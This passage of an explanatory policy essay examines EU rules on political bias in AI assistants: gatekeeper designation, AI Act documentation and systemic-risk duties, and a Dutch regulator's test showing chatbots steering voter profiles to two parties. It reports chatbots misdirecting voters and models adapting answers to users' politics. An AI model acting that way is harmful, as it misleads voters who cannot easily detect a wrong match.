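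The Commission may also apply the Digital Markets Act to the assistants themselves. Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* that large companies were telling regulators how many people use their assistants. In July the Commission confirmed that it could designate ChatGPT a gatekeeper, according to Bonini (2026) in *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU’s sights*. The Act has no category for generative AI, but it covers search engines. The Commission has already classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a separate law, and Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* argues that this makes gatekeeper designation more plausible.

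These measures fit De Bie's proposal in one important way, because none requires the Commission to judge a model's politics, but they are much milder than breaking up a company. EU antitrust law forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and winning 80% of users by offering the best assistant is not abuse. Preventing monopolies that involve no abuse would require something closer to the limits that many countries place on media ownership. De Bie mentions the media sector as a success but does not say which of its rules he would copy.

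### How people choose, and what they then read

Even in an open market, few users may choose a model for its ideological stance. Monavista Daily attributes Gemini's growth to its links with other Google products and Claude's to its usefulness at work, and adds that advertising has annoyed ChatGPT's users. It does not list politics among the reasons. Better disclosure would help users who already care about a model's stance but would not make other users care.

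People who choose a model by its ideological stance may pick one they agree with. Competition would then divide them into separate audiences, as partisan newspapers can. If models also adapt to the user's politics, as they did in the Brazilian experiment, a right-wing user could try five assistants and get right-leaning answers from most of them.

In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Adrian Kuenzler, a law professor in Hong Kong, and Stefan Schmid, a computer scientist in Berlin, take this problem more seriously than De Bie does. They argue that EU rules mostly check models before release or deal with harmful content afterwards, and that neither approach changes the incentives of companies that profit from users' attention. Such companies may prefer answers that please people to ones that inform them. Kuenzler and Schmid recommend lowering barriers to entry so that no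 single model has too much influence, and want the EU to extend the Digital Markets Act to language models.

Kuenzler and Schmid do not think competition is enough by itself, so they also want rules for models, whereas De Bie hopes competition policy can replace many such rules. They want users to have a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate answers throughout a model's life, though they leave open how millions of users would do this. They would also let outside auditors examine models and let authorities order changes to a product's design. De Bie would probably object to that last power, because an official who orders a redesign to reduce bias needs some idea of what an unbiased model looks like. Kuenzler and Schmid also expect competition to help people find the "most accurate and least partial" models, a standard that De Bie thinks nobody can define.

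### Home-grown models

Buyl and colleagues suggest that governments encourage home-grown models. The best argument for this is that competition between large companies may do little for a language that none of them serves well. Even a fairly small project can add a distinct stance to the market. Teuken, from the German OpenGPT-X project, was one of the clear outliers in their study, although it has only 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama model they tested.

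The study does not show that Teuken's stance matches local opinion, because the researchers did not question Teuken in German or compare any model's answers with public opinion surveys. A distinct stance also has little effect if hardly anyone uses the model.

A government that pays for a model may want to influence what it writes. The study included GigaChat, from the majority state-owned Russian bank Sberbank, and Jais, from the Emirati company G42. As a group, the Russian models were relatively favourable to figures associated with nationalisation and Marxism. The Arab models were relatively unfavourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The researchers could not tell whether governments, local opinion or the available texts caused these patterns.

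"Local views" are also hard to define where the state controls the press, because the views in print are largely those the government allows. A sponsor might not need to interfere, since the findings of Waight and colleagues suggest that a model trained mainly on such text could repeat official positions without being instructed to.

A national model adds an ideological stance to those available worldwide, but it can reduce variety at home if ministries and schools use it by default. A government could limit this danger by funding several independent teams and leaving public bodies free to use other models. Public broadcasting is a useful precedent that fits De Bie's comparison with the press. Many democracies fund broadcasters but leave editorial decisions to separate boards, although some governments have later filled those boards with their own supporters.

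## How the proposals relate to the EU AI Act

The policy passage in the Ghent preprint does not mention the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. De Bie made the connection in his March 2026 essay, where he criticises the Act's rules for the most capable models. He repeats the preprint's concern about monopolies there but not its call for transparency, so he does not discuss the Act's duty to document how a model was built, which is the part of the Act closest to what he and his coauthors recommended.

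### The comparison with book licensing

De Bie begins with *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 protest against an order that the English Parliament had adopted the year before. The order banned printing or selling any book or pamphlet without prior approval. Parliament hoped to control the confusion that the printing press had caused. Milton replied that forbidden ideas would still spread by word of mouth unless the state controlled every form of social activity. He also thought the order harmful because the search for truth is incompatible with a government monopoly. England abandoned the system about fifty years later, after Milton's death.

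De Bie sees the same good intentions and the same danger in the AI Act, which requires providers of large models to identify and mitigate "systemic risks" before they put a model on the market. He objects that the term is vague and covers risks to public health, public safety and society as a whole. In his view, this gives the European Commission a "convenient catch-all" for guiding the public towards the information it prefers. He accepts that Europe needs to respond to AI, partly for the sake of its sovereignty, but doubts that "a far-reaching licensing regime" is the wisest way. He would prefer stricter regulation of the market and lighter regulation of the models.

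### What companies must document, and who sees it

Article 53 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Each provider must write technical documentation that includes the items listed in Annex XI. One item is "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", which is close to the preprint's wording. Others are what the model is designed to optimise for, where the training data came from, how the provider filtered the data, and its methods for detecting "identifiable biases".

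The public sees very little of this. The Act divides the information among three audiences:

| Document | Who receives it | What it could reveal about a model's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design choices and the reasons for them, data sources, filtering, bias checks |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | The type, origin and filtering of the data, but not the reasons for design choices |
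| Summary of training content | Everyone | The main sources of training data |

Officials who receive the documentation must keep it confidential. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties and provides a standard form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the reasons for a model's design and any steps to reduce bias in the data. Companies that sign the Code must keep the form for ten years and give other firms the information they need within 14 days. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish it.

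For the most capable models, the Code also requires companies to send the AI Office a safety report. The report must include the system prompt and describe the principles the model is meant to follow and the topics on which it should refuse to answer. This is some of the most useful information for understanding why a model treats a political subject as it does. But the company only has to publish a summary, and only where publication helps to reduce risks.

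The Act already does much of what Buyl and colleagues suggest if informing a regulator is enough for them, but much less if the purpose is to help people choose a model. The public summary could show that a model learned mostly from English-language websites, but not what the company told its human judges to reward. It would also leave out most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found.

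The Act also does not require companies to document a model's political stance. The "identifiable biases" it mentions could include a political slant, but a company could test for bias against women or ethnic minorities without testing for political bias. The AI Office might then have extensive documentation on a model without knowing whether it favours the left or the right.

Confidential disclosure also has a political disadvantage that De Bie could have cited. If only the Commission knows why a model avoids a topic, journalists and voters cannot check whether the company chose this freely or under pressure from officials. Publishing the reasons would protect against the official influence he fears, so the two halves of his position support each other better than the essay suggests.

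A small national model may be exempt from most of these duties. The Act waives the documentation requirements for free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, although their makers must still publish the summary of training content. The exemption saves money for the home-grown projects that Buyl and colleagues want governments to encourage, but it also lets a government sponsor such a model without explaining its design.

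### Self-assessment instead of approval

The duties De Bie criticises apply to a much smaller group of models. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also add models to the group. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

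No official has to approve a model before its release. Under the Code, the company writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks and sends it to the AI Office. Before release, it lists the possible risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, using criteria it has set and justified itself. If they are not, it must change the model or hold it back. It also sends the AI Office its safety report before release but does not have to wait for a reply.

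Under the system Milton attacked, an English printer in 1643 needed a licenser's permission for each text. A company under the AI Act instead gives its own approval, once for the whole model rather than for each answer. De Bie is right that the Act imposes duties before release, but "licensing regime" is the wrong name for them. They are closer to the rules for machinery, where a manufacturer often checks its own product and the authorities can intervene later.

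The Commission can later demand documents, test a model itself and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike Milton's printers, companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

These powers give De Bie a better argument than the one about licensing. A company that risks losing the European market has a strong reason to avoid anything the Commission might dislike, even if the Commission never gives an order. It might train its model to refuse questions about immigration because a refusal seems safer than a controversial answer. A cautious company will remove more when the rule is vaguer. How much this matters depends on whether a political slant can count as a systemic risk.

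### What counts as a risk to society

De Bie's description of systemic risk leaves out the conditions that narrow the AI Act's definition. Article 3(65) does mention negative effects on "the society as a whole", along with public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread on a large scale.

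An ordinary political slant doesn't fit the first condition well. If a model as small as Teuken can have a pronounced stance, it is hard to argue that having one is specific to the capabilities of the largest models. The Commission could answer that the danger comes from combining a slant with a leading model's persuasive skill and huge audience. The Act's preamble gives this argument some support, since it includes negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content among its examples of systemic risk.

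The Code of Practice requires companies to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation is close to De Bie's subject. It concerns models that enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

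A campaign would do this if it used a chatbot to work out each voter's fears and exploit them to mislead that voter, but a model that describes environmentalists a little more warmly than nationalists does not obviously do so. In the Brazilian experiment, models moved towards the user's politics. That case falls between the other two, because nobody had designed the models to mislead but a campaign could exploit the same tendency.

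De Bie's criticism applies better to the Code's more open-ended duty, under which companies must also list for themselves the possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them are systemic. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, point out that the Code's examples include "radicalising" and "hateful" content. These words could cover legitimate opinions about immigration, gender identity or the war in Gaza. The company first decides what they mean, but it knows that the AI Office will read its reasoning.

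The definition can also be used to argue against censorship. EU fundamental rights include the freedom of information that De Bie defends, so a company could record excessive refusal of political questions as a risk in itself. The Commission must respect that freedom too, but whether this would restrain it in practice depends on how willing companies are to sue their regulator.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

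On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected to chatbots' political answers and warned people not to ask chatbots how to vote.

The authority built voter profiles from the statements in Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that compare a person's views with the parties' programmes. Each profile matched the positions of one party. The authority then asked four well-known chatbots to name the three best parties for each profile (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026).

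In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). These were the PVV, Geert Wilders' radical right-wing party, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the share was above 80%. If each of the ten parties named in the press release had come first equally often, any two together would have come first in 20% of cases. The chatbots almost never put the Christian democratic CDA first, even when a profile matched its positions exactly.

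The chatbots sent most progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most conservative ones to the PVV, and almost never recommended a party in the centre. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect. It is a different fault from leaning left or right, and a questionnaire that averaged a chatbot's answers might place the chatbot in the middle, because errors in the two directions would partly cancel out.

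Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who work on free speech at Vanderbilt University, report that the authority shared its findings with the Commission, and they connect the case to the Act's systemic-risk duties. The press release relies instead on the Act's strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and argues that AI systems that give voting advice should start to meet them. The Act lists systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk.

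The word "intended" is a problem for the authority because its own press release states that nobody developed these chatbots as voting aids, and some companies say they try to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. A company could therefore argue that its product falls outside the category. The authority's demand is easier to defend as a proposal for what the law should cover than as a finding that someone has broken it.

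The authority came closer to De Bie's concern in February 2026, when it warned in a periodic report that systemic risks could arise as people use AI more in politics. The report's chapter on systemic risks also mentioned the voting test. But the authority uses "systemic risk" more broadly than the Act does. Its other examples include automated share trading, discrimination in recruitment and heavy dependence on a single AI supplier. De Bie would want competition policy to address that dependence.

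Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt make much the same argument as De Bie. Europeans read partisan newspapers and watch talk shows that tell them how to vote, so the two ask why a chatbot should have to meet a stricter standard of neutrality, and how anyone could measure neutrality without bias. They would rather have many models with different assumptions, including open-source ones that developers can adapt, and would narrow or remove the systemic-risk provisions. They warn that a future government with less respect for free speech could abuse such vague powers.

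Their examples of abuse offer only limited support for this warning. They mention European threats against social media platforms, but those concerned a different law, the Digital Services Act. They also cite a Turkish court that partially blocked Grok in July 2025 for insulting President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. That case shows how a state can censor a chatbot, but the court was outside the EU and objected to insults, not to a risk assessment.

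The regulator has a stronger case for protecting voters than the comparison with newspapers suggests. Readers usually know which side a partisan newspaper is on, but someone who asks a chatbot which party fits their opinions wants a correct match and can't easily notice a wrong one. Monique Verdier, the authority's vice-chair, said that chatbots may send voters to the wrong party without their knowing it, which affects the integrity of elections. The risk may also be growing among young people, since 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the whole population.

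The test also avoids much of De Bie's objection to neutrality requirements. If a user's answers match the CDA exactly and the chatbot recommends the PVV, the chatbot has made a mistake, whatever one thinks of either party. The test still involves some judgement, because the makers of Kieskompas and StemWijzer decide which issues to ask about and where each party stands. But they explain their decisions openly, and parties and journalists can dispute them. The authority weakened its case by announcing that chatbots "pretend to be neutral", because its best evidence is about accuracy.

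Its remedy, that companies prevent all use of chatbots for voting advice, is harder to defend. If companies do this by blocking questions about parties, voters will also lose useful answers, such as an explanation of two parties' housing plans. Sending people who ask for a recommendation to StemWijzer, while still answering questions about policy, would deal with most of the problem and restrict freedom of information less.

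More competition would not have prevented this error. The test covered chatbots from rival companies, including OpenAI, xAI and France's Mistral, and a voter who consulted all of them could have received the same wrong answer several times. Transparency might have helped more. The authority complains that nobody can find out why a chatbot recommends a particular party, because the models are closed to inspection. The Ghent researchers faced the same obstacle.

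### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as those in the Ghent study, have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and writes that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build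 on other firms' models, and has appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing.

None of these steps is aimed at political content. The questions about Article 55 may well cover harmful manipulation, since the Code requires companies to assess it, but asking how a company assesses manipulation is very different from telling it what its model should write about a political party. So far, enforcement of the Act has provided no example of the political steering that De Bie predicts, but a few months of document requests are too little evidence to show that it won't happen.

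The digital omnibus law, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital rules, mainly affects other parts of the Act. The proposal delayed some of them by 12 to 18 months, including the high-risk requirements that the Dutch authority wants to apply to voting advice. It also put the AI Office in charge of supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. This would give the Commission more direct control over the best-known chatbots and leave national authorities with less. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt had hoped that legislators would use the simplification talks to cut back the systemic-risk duties, but the AI Office was still asking companies about those duties in August.

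The Commission's response to the Dutch findings could be an early sign of how it understands its powers. It would be enforcing accuracy if it asked companies to correct mismatches between users' answers and the parties' programmes. But asking them to recommend centrist parties more often would mean deciding what a balanced answer looks like, which would make De Bie's comparison with Milton's licensers much more convincing.
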